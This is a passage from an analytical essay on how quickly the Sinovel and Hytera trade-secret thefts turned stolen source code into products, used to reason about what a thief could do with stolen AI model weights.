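# Stolen source code in the thief's own products, and what it suggests about stolen AI model weights

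## What a thief gets when the stolen thing is software

Trade secrets are confidential information that gives a business an advantage over its competitors. Some thefts of trade secrets yield a design, such as drawings, specifications or the recipe for a material, which the thief's engineers must then learn to build. Others yield software, which anyone with a copy can run on a suitable computer. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, took control software from its American supplier, American Superconductor, and the Chinese radio maker Hytera took the code for Motorola's digital radios. A stolen design can take years to turn into a product. How long stolen software takes also matters for artificial intelligence, because a trained AI model is a set of computer files, and someone who copies those files may be able to use the model.

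### From source code to a working device

Suppose an engineer is writing a program to control an electric water heater. She writes a few lines that switch the heating element off if the water is hotter than 60 degrees and on if it is colder than 55. Next to the number 60 she adds a note for her colleagues: "Do not raise this. The sensor reads low once limescale builds up." These lines are source code, the text of a program as its engineers write and change it. Programmers call her note a comment. In *Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd v Motorola Solutions Inc* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what Hytera had copied. The judges described comments as statements, typically in English, that help engineers with the later development of the code.

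The heater's chip cannot execute this text, so a program called a compiler first translates it into object code, a machine-readable form that runs but is hard for people to read or alter. The translation removes the comment and, usually, many of the names the engineer gave to the quantities in her program. Another program, the linker, combines the object code with ready-made pieces, such as the routine that turns the sensor's voltage into a temperature, to produce a single file. The factory writes that file into the memory of the heater's control board as firmware, which is software installed in a device to operate its hardware. The heater then switches off at 60 degrees without its users needing to know why.

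A thief who has the source code can do almost anything the original engineers could. He can read the comments, change the limit, add a timer, delete the owner's name and compile the result. He can also port the program, which means adapting it to hardware or other software it was not written for. If his heaters use a different chip and sensor, a compiler for the new chip will do much of the translation, but his engineers must rewrite the routine that reads the sensor and check that 60 is still a safe limit. They also need the right compiler settings and the ready-made components that the program depends on, and they must find or recreate any that he did not take before the program will run.

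A thief who has only the object code can use it most quickly by copying the firmware, byte for byte, onto identical hardware. It then works at once (unless the maker has added a lock), even if the thief understands none of it. On a different chip the same file is normally useless. Changing it is also laborious. Engineers can disassemble object code into a more readable list of the processor's instructions, but the Federal Court of Australia accepted that none of the higher concepts in the original source code can be discerned from such a list. When Motorola's expert had some of Hytera's compiled files disassembled, he got back mostly the names of files and functions. For a program as short as the heater's, the court's statement is probably too strong, since a patient engineer would soon work out that the number 60 is a temperature, though not recover the warning about limescale.

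Thieves can also use object code in pieces. Programmers often compile parts of a program into a library, a bundle of routines that other programs can call. Someone who knows a routine's name, what inputs it takes and what it returns can build the library into a new product without seeing its source code, though he cannot easily repair the library when it fails.

A design document spares the thief's programmers the work of deciding what the program should do, but they still have to write it. The document for a water heater might specify that the water must stay between 55 and 60 degrees and list the sensor's characteristics. Writing the heater's program takes an afternoon, but writing the software for a digital radio can take years.

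### Why stolen designs are hard to use

Much of what a design's owner knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that people hold and documents do not fully record, and even the owner can lose it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, give an example in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019). When the US Navy began to refurbish the warheads of its Trident missiles in the 1990s, it could not reproduce Fogbank, an aerogel from the 1980s. The people who had worked on the material had retired or moved on and had left no written details. Making it again took $69 million and more than a decade, even though the Navy had far better access to the original programme than any spy would have had.

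A thief also needs people who can understand what he has taken. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

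Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can only partly make up for missing knowledge by hiring. Much of what a company's laboratories rely on is tacit and specific to that company, so newcomers learn it only by working there, and they cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in. This is a reason not to assume that a thief who recruits the victim's engineers, as Hytera did, can use their knowledge right away. But the argument concerns what a newcomer must learn about his new employer, and a recruit who brings the victim's code with him may already know that code very well.

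Scholars of technology theft expect stolen designs to be hard to use because the documents leave out tacit knowledge, and the thief must already have the laboratories, test sites and specialists to make sense of the rest. Software might be an exception because the copied file is itself the working part, and a compiler will translate it even if the thief doesn't understand it.

The Gillis' 2018 article, *Why China has not Caught up yet*, disputes a common assumption in international relations theory that latecomers can close a military gap cheaply by free riding on the leaders' research. Its argument is about weapons, and it would be a stretch to read it as a finding about firmware. Cohen and Levinthal leave more room for the exception, describing an extreme case in which a firm can assimilate outside knowledge without any specialised expertise, so that its own research makes no difference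 to how well it learns. Copying firmware onto an identical board comes close to that case. Porting code written for another company's chip is further from it, because they also hold that learning is easier when the outside knowledge is simple and fits the firm's own needs, and such code fits badly. On this reasoning, the time a software thief needs should depend heavily on how much of the code he has to change.

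### Model weights and inference code

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine its outputs. A training program, not an engineer, sets them. It feeds the model huge amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

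A file of weights does nothing until other software uses it. Inference code is the software that loads model weights and computes the model's outputs. Consider a single unit of a model, with two weights, 0.5 and −1. If the numbers 2 and 3 come in, the inference code multiplies each by its weight and adds the results:

(0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 3) = −2

Many models then apply a rule, called an activation function, to the result. One common rule replaces every negative result with zero, so this unit would pass on 0. A thief who had the two weights but did not know the rule might pass on −2 instead, and the mistake would feed into every later calculation. A large model repeats steps like this across billions of weights.

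So far there are only opinions about how much a thief could do with the weights alone. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant thought that a thief could learn a good deal about the architecture from the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers, and could try the standard activation functions one after another. Another guessed that reconstruction would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novel features the model had. The same participant found the scenario unrealistic, since a thief who reached the weights could probably take important parts of the code as well. Nobody in the discussion had tried it, but the point about the code is sensible.

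Much like object code, weights work even for someone who doesn't know what any particular number is for, and a thief can take them whole. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them in this respect with the methods behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. It adds that the weights can reveal some of those methods. Still, a thief might use a stolen model for years without being able to train its successor, just as someone with only the heater's firmware could sell heaters but not write the next version.

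Stolen weights resemble object code, but the thief can alter them by further training, or fine-tuning. He shows the model examples of the behaviour he wants, and a program adjusts the numbers. The thief of the water heater's compiled firmware cannot change it this way. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that the owners of models can easily fine-tune them for particular tasks. The practice is routine with open-weight models, AI models whose weights the developer has published for others to run. According to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), practitioners increasingly download such models, fine-tune them on private data and put them into service, and they often run model code that came with the weights.

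A stolen model also costs more to run than stolen firmware. Every heater contains its own cheap chip, so one more copy of the firmware costs almost nothing. A large model needs powerful computers each time somebody uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing needed to train leading models levels off while the computing needed to run them grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, and running it would make up most of his total cost if he wanted to serve as many users as the leading developers do. A thief who wanted the model for a few narrow tasks would pay far less.

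### Measuring how fast a thief puts software to use

There are three ways to measure time for the same theft. Time to first run is the time from the theft until the stolen software first works for the thief. Time to product is the time from the theft until a product containing the stolen software is sold or put into service. Lead time saved is how much earlier the thief's product arrived than it would have without the theft.

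Suppose a rival obtains the heater company's source code at month 0. By month 1 its engineers have compiled the code and run it on a shop-bought heater, so the time to first run is one month. They then port the program to the rival's own control board, test it and get it through safety certification, and the first heaters go on sale in month 14. The rival had been writing its own program, which would have put a heater on sale in month 20. The lead time saved is six months.

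Other thieves could take the same code and do better or worse. All the figures below are invented. They are in months from the theft, except in the last column, which shows the difference between the two columns before it.

| Thief | Time to first run | Time to product | Launch without the theft | Lead time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own program under way | 1 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Has its own program, stuck on one hard fault | 1 | 14 | 50 | 36 |
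| Has no program and few engineers | 5 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Copies the firmware onto identical boards | 1 | 3 | 20 | 17 |

Three of these thieves have the software running after a month, and they save between six months and three years. The firm with few engineers takes far longer than the others but still saves more time than the competent firm in the top row, which would have had its own heater fairly soon anyway. The firm stuck on one fault saves the most. This fits the Gillis' view, published in The Washington Post, that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and faces only one hurdle or a few.

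The long wait between the software's first run and a finished product is also realistic. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the project's cost, according to the Gillis report. Software that runs on a test bench may still need much more work before a customer can rely on it.

The evidence for these measures varies in quality. A first run happens in private, and outsiders learn its date only if messages or logs survive. Sales dates are usually public. Lead time saved is always an estimate, because it compares the actual launch with one that never happened. When the Federal Court of Australia dealt with the finding that Hytera reached the market at least 15 months early, the 15 months were measured against a launch that Hytera's own struggling project never made. Lead time saved can't be calculated if the thief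 would never have finished a product without the theft. It also leaves out quality, so a thief who launches six months early with a much better heater than he could have designed has gained more than six months.

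## How Sinovel ran American Superconductor's control code in its turbines

American Superconductor (AMSC) sold Sinovel the electronics that controlled its wind turbines. When an AMSC engineer copied source code for Sinovel in March 2011, thousands of Sinovel's turbines in Chinese wind farms already contained AMSC's hardware. Less than three months later, Sinovel was running a modified version of the code. Sinovel most resembles the hypothetical thief in the table above who copies firmware onto identical boards, except that Sinovel could also change the code.

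### What the stolen software did

The wind varies, but an electricity grid needs current at a steady frequency and voltage. A turbine therefore contains a power converter, a set of fast electronic switches that turns the generator's uneven output into current the grid can accept. It also contains a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that adjusts the angle of the blades and turns the machine to face the wind. The electronics in a 1.5-megawatt turbine cost up to $200,000, according to *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012).

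AMSC's PM3000 was a power converter of this kind. Its software regulated the flow of electricity from the turbine to the grid and worked with another AMSC program for low-voltage ride-through (LVRT), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*.

LVRT deals with brief drops in the grid's voltage, such as those caused by a tree falling on a power line. Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so if the voltage halves, a turbine must supply twice the current to deliver the same power, and that much current can destroy the converter. The simplest protection is to disconnect the turbine. Losing one turbine barely affects the grid, but if hundreds disconnect together, the grid loses as much supply as if a power station had failed, and the disturbance may spread. LVRT software makes the converter limit the current and stay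 connected until the voltage recovers.

Thousands of Chinese turbines lacked low-voltage ride-through (LVRT). In April 2011, 1,346 of them shut down suddenly and disrupted the grid in two provinces, which Riley and Vance write that LVRT would have prevented. The shutdown came a month after the theft, so it can't have motivated it, but China was already proposing rules that would require owners to add LVRT to existing turbines. All of Sinovel's existing 1.5-megawatt turbines ran on AMSC's electronics, so Sinovel would have had to go back to AMSC to upgrade them honestly.

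### A customer in debt to its supplier

Sinovel had grown into the world's second-largest turbine maker in less than four years, and AMSC had grown with it. In the three months to June 2010, Sinovel accounted for 72 per cent of AMSC's $97.2 million revenue, according to American Superconductor's *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator.

By the end of 2010 China had more than 80 turbine makers in a market that analysts thought could support about ten. The price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine was falling and would eventually drop by 40 per cent, and Sinovel had $1.7 billion of unsold stock. Sinovel's multi-year contracts with AMSC kept the price of the electronics steady, so AMSC's share of the cost of a Sinovel turbine rose from 12 per cent in 2008 to 18 per cent in 2011. Louis Schwartz, a consultant on the Chinese wind industry who gave Riley and Vance the 2011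 figure, saw a motive in this because, he said, everyone except AMSC was being squeezed.

According to the indictment, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million in March 2011 for goods and services it had already received, and had signed contracts to buy over $700 million more. AMSC later gave journalists a lower figure for the debt, $70 million for components already shipped. In a statement on 5 April 2011, AMSC (2011) mentioned about $56 million of unpaid shipments, but this was the amount whose accounting it was reviewing and may not have been the whole debt.

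AMSC knew that a Chinese customer might try to copy its products. Daniel McGahn, who designed its Chinese operations and became chief executive in June 2011, had AMSC make its firmware in the United States and ship it to Asia. He interviewed 400 people to hire the first 30 employees in China. AMSC kept the source code of its turbine control system on a server in Klagenfurt, Austria, that nobody could reach from the internet, and the PM3000 source code on a computer in Middleton, Wisconsin. Staff needed authorisation and a password to use AMSC's system, according to CleanTechies' *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil*, a patent attorney's summary of the indictment.

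AMSC had encrypted its software in the turbines so that only someone with the right key could read it. Its quarterly report also refers to "technical protection measures" on the PM3000 converters, without describing them. Trial versions of the software were supposed to shut the turbine down after an expiry date.

A thief who has the source code doesn't have to unscramble the compiled file in the turbine, because he can compile his own. He still has to make the converter accept it, and AMSC believed its engineer had used the source code to write a modification that bypassed the encryption and removed the other protections.

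### From the download to the first turbines

The engineer was Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He had been travelling to China since 2006 and had become close to Sinovel's staff, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. Sinovel began recruiting him in 2010. That December he sent his AMSC contract to Sinovel employees to review, and by January 2011 they were looking for a Beijing flat for him.

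Green Building Law Update's *Criminal Conviction in Trade Secret Theft of the Wind* (2018) reproduces part of the indictment. On or about 26 February, Zhao Haichun, a technology manager at Sinovel, emailed Karabasevic a contract worth 11 million renminbi, or about $1.7 million, for work from May 2011 to June 2017. The contract would roughly double Karabasevic's pay, and it made it look as though he would spend part of that time working for a maker of turbine blades. PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that he was also promised $20,000.

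On or about 7 March, Karabasevic connected over the internet to the computer in Wisconsin and copied the PM3000 development folder, including the source code. AMSC did not know at first how much he had taken. In September 2011 it thought Sinovel had received source code for the turbine control software but only binary code (object code) for part of the PM3000. The indictment, two years later, also charged the theft of the PM3000 source code.

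Karabasevic gave notice the same month. On 31 March Sinovel refused a delivery of parts, and AMSC told investors it thought Sinovel wanted to reduce its parts inventory before accepting more. Sinovel said it refused because AMSC's equipment did not comply with China's new grid requirements, according to *Trial Over Theft of Wind Technology Spotlights U.S.-China Tensions* (Ailworth, 2018).

Karabasevic later confessed to the Austrian police that he had worked on the code for five days in his Beijing flat, beginning on 10 May. He then travelled to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it in working turbines. The indictment alleges that Zhao wrote to him on Skype on or about 2 June from a wind farm in Gansu, in north-western China. Zhao reported that he had copied the LVRT update to 21 turbines, that they had passed a "voltage sag" test, and that it was "all because of you".

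AMSC found the copy within days. Three of its technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert to find out why it was still turning after AMSC's trial software should have stopped it. They sent the turbine's software to Klagenfurt, where colleagues recognised it as a modified version of AMSC's code. McGahn heard the result on 15 June. Logs from the turbine showed that somebody had loaded altered code on 2 June and again on 10 June. AMSC had narrowed the suspects to three employees, and only Karabasevic had been in China on both days.

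Austrian police arrested him on 1 July, and he pleaded guilty that September. Riley and Vance report a sentence of one year in jail and two on probation, while Power Magazine reports three years in prison and an order to pay AMSC $270,000. These may be the same sentence, with two of the three years suspended.

On or about 25 October 2011, according to the indictment, Sinovel loaded software compiled from the modified PM3000 source code into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts. AMSC had already begun suing Sinovel in China six weeks earlier. FBI agents found four turbines with this software in 2012. *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets* (Shepard, 2013) places them in Charlestown, Fairhaven and Scituate.

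| Event | Date in 2011 | Days after the theft | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabasevic copies the PM3000 folder | 7 March | 0 | Indictment; prosecutors presented it at trial |
| He starts adapting the code in Beijing | 10 May | 64 | His confession |
| 21 turbines in Gansu pass the test | 2 June | 87 | Allegation in the indictment; turbine logs show an upload that day |
| McGahn learns of the copied software | 15 June | 100 | Press interviews |
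| More than 1,000 turbines run the code | By July | About 116 | AMSC's claim in a Chinese court |
| Sinovel loads a turbine in Charlestown | 25 October | 232 | Allegation in the indictment; prosecutors presented the use, but their public summary gives no date |

Time to first run was therefore at most 87 days. It may have been a couple of weeks shorter, because Karabasevic had finished his five days of programming by the middle of May and then tested the code in turbines. More than two months passed between his copying the code and starting work on it in Beijing. Sinovel may have been waiting for him to arrive, since the contract Zhao sent him was due to begin in May. The test in Gansu took place 23 days after he started work.

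Time to product is harder to determine, because the Gansu turbines were both a test and a commercial installation. If they kept the new software after the test, it was in service after 87 days. A more cautious choice is the date by which Sinovel was using the code widely. AMSC told a Beijing court that Sinovel was using it in more than 1,000 turbines by July, about four months after the theft. In September 2011, McGahn had spoken only of "hundreds", according to Greentech Media's *American Superconductor Files Suit Against China Wind Giant Sinovel*. Both numbers come from a company seeking damages, but even the lower one describes a product in use. The Charlestown turbine sets an outer limit of seven and a half months, which includes the time taken to build, ship and erect it.

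The verdict does not settle every date in the table, because a jury can convict a company of conspiracy without agreeing on each act in the indictment. The trial summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* includes the 7 March download and the use of the compiled code in Massachusetts, but not the test in Gansu. The Gansu date is still fairly secure, because the date in the turbine logs matches the one in the Skype message and Karabasevic confessed to the work that led up to the test.

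AMSC discovered the theft in June 2011, according to a litigation update it issued later, which EE World published. AMSC's quarterly report, signed on 23 September 2011, already describes the stolen code, Karabasevic's arrest in July and the legal actions that AMSC had begun on 13 September. Duane Morris' *Three Lessons from the Conviction of Sinovel Wind Group* (2018), an article from an American law firm, wrongly puts the discovery in 2013. The firm probably confused it with the American indictment, which came that year.

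### Why it took so little time

Sinovel's turbines already contained the hardware that AMSC had written the code for. Sinovel had also hired an engineer who knew the code, and the change it wanted was small. Because Sinovel had all three advantages at once, it is hard to say how much time each one saved.

Sinovel avoided most of the work of porting because AMSC had written the turbine control code specifically for Sinovel's 1.5-megawatt machines, which already had PM3000 converters installed. AMSC's engineers had already matched the software to the sensors, the switches and the generator. Sinovel also knew that the code could run its turbines, because it had done so for years under a legitimate sale.

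In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened a turbine at another site and found that somebody had replaced the AMSC converter with a nearly identical one from Dalian Guotong Electric. Sinovel's president, Han Junliang, had helped to create Guotong the year before. The Guotong converter ran on an older version of AMSC's control software. Riley and Vance report that Sinovel obtained this version in 2010 and that its own engineers decrypted it. Nobody has published the date the converter first worked, but Sinovel must have got it working less than 19 months after obtaining the software.

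The replacement converter suggests that a thief can make his own compatible hardware. Guotong could copy the hardware the software was written for, which may be easier than adapting the software to different hardware. McGahn said in September 2011 that AMSC's encryption had been effective and that "outright theft was necessary". That claim is weaker if Sinovel's engineers had decrypted an older version on their own, because the encryption would then have only slowed them down.

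Karabasevic's experience helped him finish the work in five days. Someone new to a large control program could spend that long finding out which files mattered. The delay that Cohen and Levinthal expect with new recruits hardly applied to him, because he was working on his old employer's code, in turbines he had been visiting for years. But he may not have known all of the code equally well, because AMSC had developed the PM3000 software in Wisconsin, while his department was in Austria.

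Zhao's message is weak evidence that Sinovel could not have managed without Karabasevic. Zhao gives him all the credit, but that is the kind of thing people write to a new colleague after a good day. The engineers who had decrypted the older software might well have adapted the new code too. Even if they had taken ten times as long as Karabasevic did, they would have needed only 50 days.

Sinovel's goal was also modest. AMSC had already written a program to meet the proposed grid standards, so Karabasevic only had to get AMSC's method for riding through voltage dips into turbines that lacked it and remove the protections. The result was easy to check by seeing whether a turbine stayed connected when the voltage dipped. Such a test can miss faults that appear only after months of use, and Ailworth describes the software that AMSC found as an "imperfect replica", but Sinovel evidently thought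 it good enough to install in more turbines.

The hardware probably mattered most. Sinovel might have lost some weeks or a few months without Karabasevic, but if its turbines hadn't contained AMSC's converters, it would have had to rewrite the parts of the code that drive the electronics or copy the electronics, as Guotong did. Hytera, which had to fit Motorola's code into its own radios, took longer even though it had hired Motorola's engineers.

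The theft may have saved Sinovel very little time. AMSC already had the LVRT program, and buying the upgrade might have been just as quick. The theft did save Sinovel money. According to the indictment, the aim was to produce and upgrade turbines while avoiding more than $800 million in payments to AMSC. If Sinovel would otherwise have refused to deal with AMSC and written its own program, the theft may have saved it years or no time, depending on how far its own engineers had got.

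### The 800 engineers

After Karabasevic confessed, Sinovel called his account "completely false" and denied ever buying trade secrets from him. It said that "more than five years of development" and the work of over 800 engineers had put it far ahead of the industry, and that it had no need of AMSC's secrets. In a slightly different earlier statement, Sinovel accused AMSC of failing to supply upgrades on time and said this had forced it to develop its own LVRT solution. Sinovel also complained about the quality of AMSC's converters and filed countersuits for $207 million.

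Despite the denial, a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel on 24 January 2018, after an 11-day trial, of conspiracy to commit trade secret theft, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. Prosecutors said the evidence showed that Sinovel had persuaded Karabasevic to steal the source code and had then put software compiled from it into the Massachusetts turbines.

Sinovel most likely did not yet have an LVRT program of its own, or had one that did not work well enough. If it had a working program in the spring of 2011, it's difficult to see why it offered $1.7 million to an AMSC engineer and put him to work on AMSC's code as soon as he reached Beijing. It is even harder to explain why Sinovel was still installing that code in October, when AMSC was suing it and its own program would have been much safer to use. The jury did not have to decide whether Sinovel's 800 engineers could have written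 an LVRT program. They quite possibly could have, since other companies had done it and Sinovel's staff were evidently good enough to break AMSC's encryption.

### What the theft cost AMSC and Sinovel

AMSC's revenue fell from $97.2 million in the three months to June 2010 to $9.1 million in the same months of 2011, and a profit of $9.2 million became a loss of $37.7 million. Its shares fell 40 per cent the day after it announced the refused delivery. According to evidence at the trial, the company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. It closed a site in Wisconsin, and WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) reports that the stock options AMSC had used to attract employees became worthless.

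Only part of this followed from the copying. Sinovel refused AMSC's goods on 31 March, two months before the test in Gansu, and had been falling behind on its payments since 2010. AMSC later had to restate its accounts for the second half of that year because it had booked sales to Chinese customers that might never pay. There was a glut of turbines and prices were falling, so Sinovel would probably have cut its orders anyway. But it would have had more reason to reach an agreement with AMSC if it had still needed AMSC's software. The court attributed a large part of the damage to the theft, which it found had caused AMSC more than $550 million in losses.

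In July 2018 the court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, or $500,000 for each of three counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* describes this as the statutory maximum, but press reports before the trial had put the maximum at $4.8 billion, which is twice the alleged loss of $800 million for each count. The court also put Sinovel on probation for a year, until it had paid what it owed AMSC under a private settlement. A further $850,000 went to other victims, whom the law firm Orrick identifies as the operators of the Massachusetts turbines.

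AMSC had got little from the Chinese courts by then. It had claimed $1.2 billion there, but its copyright cases were held up for years by disputes over which court should hear them. One reached China's Supreme People's Court after two courts in Hainan had ruled against AMSC (AMSC, 2013). The Supreme People's Court eventually ruled for AMSC on this question in both cases and sent them back to the courts where they had begun. AMSC was still waiting for a first hearing in either case when it published its annual report for the 2013 financial year.

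The two companies settled on 3 July 2018, three days before the expected sentencing date. Sinovel agreed to pay $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found, with $32.5 million due that week and $25 million within ten months of sentencing. Both sides agreed to withdraw their cases in China and to release each other from all commercial claims once Sinovel had paid in full.

In return, AMSC granted Sinovel a non-exclusive licence to use some of its intellectual property, but only in Sinovel's doubly fed turbines, whose generators feed the grid partly through a converter and partly directly (AMSC, 2018). AMSC's announcement does not list the licensed property, but it presumably includes the control software, since the companies had been fighting over it. The licence would have ended if Sinovel had missed the second payment, but AMSC reported on 27 December 2018 that the money had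 arrived.

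## How Hytera built its digital radios from Motorola's code

Hytera started selling digital two-way radios containing Motorola's code in March 2010, about two years after Motorola engineers began copying files for it. Sinovel took less than three months to use the code it stole, but its turbines already contained its victim's hardware. Hytera was still designing its radio when the code arrived, and its engineers had to make the code and the radio work together.

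### What the firmware in a digital radio does

Police forces, fire services and factories use two-way radios to let one person talk to many others at once. An analogue radio sends a signal that resembles the speaker's voice. A digital mobile radio, or DMR, turns the voice into numbers first. In April 2005 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published a standard for these radios. It lets two conversations share one channel by taking turns of 30 milliseconds. Each radio has to compress speech into short bursts, switch its transmitter on and off very quickly and keep its clock in step with the other radios, and its firmware does much of this work.

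When a firefighter presses the talk button, the radio's user-facing code registers the press, determines what it means on the current channel and shows her whom she is calling. Motorola's engineers called this part of their software the Darwin Ergonomics Platform. One of its programs, Xlate, translated the user's actions into instructions for the rest of the radio.

Signal-processing code, which Motorola runs on a separate digital signal processor (DSP), then evens out the loudness of her voice, compresses the speech and cuts it into bursts. It adds extra data so that the receiving radio can detect errors, and a pattern that the receiving radio uses to set its clock. It represents the data by shifting the frequency of the radio wave between four levels. If the levels are slightly off, the receiver can't tell them apart and loses the message.

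The circuits that all this code operates differ from one radio to another, so Motorola's engineers wrote a hardware abstraction layer (HAL) between the circuits and the rest of the code. To start the transmitter, another program calls a routine in the HAL, and that routine controls the chip, much as one routine in the water heater's program reads the temperature sensor. In principle, engineers can move the software to a different radio by rewriting the HAL and leaving most of the other code unchanged.

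Motorola took about four years to bring its digital radios to market. It began serious work on them in 2003, finished the first version of the software in February 2007, and started selling the radios in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of that year.

### Hytera's project before the theft

In 2005 Hytera, which made analogue radios, put a Professor Sun in charge of developing a digital one. By September 2007 his team's equipment could exchange voice and data with a Motorola radio.

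Accounts differ on whether this equipment counted as a prototype. On appeal, the Federal Court of Australia wrote that Hytera had a prototype by September 2007. But G.S. Kok, the former Motorola engineer who took over from Sun five months later, told Hytera's president he was surprised that "we do not have a prototype radio after 3 years". *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024), the American appeal opinion, describes Hytera failing for years before it turned to theft.

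In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd (Liability)*, the Australian trial judge, Perram (2022), explains how both sides could be right. Sun's team had connected several circuit boards to an aerial, a microphone and an ordinary PC, which ran much of the software. The equipment worked in a laboratory, but Perram thought it was "not really a prototype in any useful sense".

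The work was also leading to a radio few customers would have wanted. Late in 2007 Sun's team told Hytera's president, Chen Qingzhou, that their design had about 1,200 components, compared with about 800 in Motorola's. Hytera's radio would cost more and drain its battery faster. The team had tried to meet the standard first and left price and battery life until later. Sun recommended a review with the power to "overturn the existing platform and do it again".

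The software was in poor condition too. The radio could not detect whether a signal was present on a channel, and nobody had tested how well it coped with interference. Hytera had not yet written a proper user interface or the operating system to run it. Many parts of the program could change the same data in memory, so fixing one part might break another. In July 2008 one of the engineers from Motorola called the code a "Monolithic, Spaghetti System".

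Sun nevertheless expected a launch in early 2009. An expert witness for Hytera, Mr Grimmett, agreed that little remained except to turn the prototype into a product. Motorola's expert, Professor Rangan, thought Hytera would have had to discard and rewrite the protocol software, which governs how data passes through the radio. Perram considered Sun honest but too fond of his own work. He found that the prototype needed at least two more years of work and could not have led to a launch before mid-2011.

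Hytera could not easily wait that long, because Motorola was already selling its digital radios, and in 2011 the US Federal Communications Commission was due to stop approving radio equipment that used spectrum inefficiently.

### What the engineers brought from Motorola

In June 2007, Chen approached G.S. Kok, who was working for Motorola in Malaysia. Hytera offered him 600,000 shares, worth roughly $2.5 million when the company went public, according to Hamilton. Kok arrived in Shenzhen on 11 February 2008. Two weeks later he emailed Chen that the radio had more than 1,100 parts and that the team expected to need 24 months to reach production. He also asked for experts from Motorola's offices in Penang and Chengdu. He recruited 12 Motorola engineers over the following months, and by late August the team had grown from just over 20 people to 60.

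One of the recruits, Sam Chia, had worked on Motorola's signal-processing software. According to Motorola's logs, he opened 12,984 documents between 11 March 2008 and his departure on 21 May, compared with 337 in the previous four and a half years.

Another recruit, Y.T. Kok, stopped going to Motorola's office on 4 June 2008 and started at Hytera six days later, but he remained a Motorola employee until October and could still use its systems. Hamilton writes that in June Kok downloaded more than a hundred documents in answer to specific requests from Hytera about problems it had not solved. Hytera could therefore ask for material it found it was missing, whereas a thief who copies everything in one night may have no way to go back for more.

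It is less clear who took the source code. A very large quantity of it was once on the laptop of Peiyi Huang, another engineer from Motorola. Perram looked briefly through the logs for Chia and Y.T. Kok and did not find source code on that scale, so he thought Huang had probably taken it herself. According to the appeal court's summary, the engineers took all the source code for Motorola's radio.

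They also brought their knowledge of how Motorola's radios worked. On 23 June 2008, a week after Chia joined, Roger Zhang, a Hytera engineer, sent him 12 questions that had troubled the team "for a long time". Zhang asked, for instance, how Motorola's repeaters handled incoming data and how much memory its protocol software occupied. Chia and Y.T. Kok answered all of them the same day. In November Zhang asked whether another user should be able to interrupt in the pause after somebody finishes speaking, and Chia told him to do the same as Motorola. An outsider would have had to work out much of this from the code, and some of it may not have been in the code at all.

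| Event | Date | Months before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| G.S. Kok arrives at Hytera | 11 February 2008 | 25 |
| Chia begins opening documents in bulk | 11 March 2008 | 24 |
| Y.T. Kok downloads documents that Hytera requested | June 2008 | 21 |
| Hytera decides to remove a chip from its design | By 2 July 2008 | 20 |
| Chia sends colleagues a library of signal-processing routines | 20 February 2009 | 12 |
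| Hytera's own target for the launch | June or July 2009 | 8 to 9 |
| Hytera launches its radios | Early March 2010 | 0 |

Hytera therefore took about 21 months to get from the June downloads to a product, or 24 months from the start of Chia's downloads. The June date may be the better starting point for the code. On 25 June Chia was already proposing to use parts of Motorola's software, so he either had them by then or expected to get them soon.

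Motorola had taken about four years, roughly twice as long. But Hytera had been working on its own radio since 2005, and some of that work went into the final product. From that start, Hytera took about five years and needed Motorola's code to finish.

Nobody has published when Motorola's code first ran in Hytera's hardware. The library that Chia circulated in February 2009 included routines for detecting a signal and for muting the speaker when there is none. Perram inferred that Hytera had derived both from Motorola's code. If they worked, the code first ran in Hytera's hardware at most about eight months after the June downloads.

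### Removing a chip from the design

Sun's design had three processors: a DSP, a general-purpose processor, and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after it is made. The FPGA converted data into radio signals and back. Motorola's radios did this in software on the DSP and needed only two processors.

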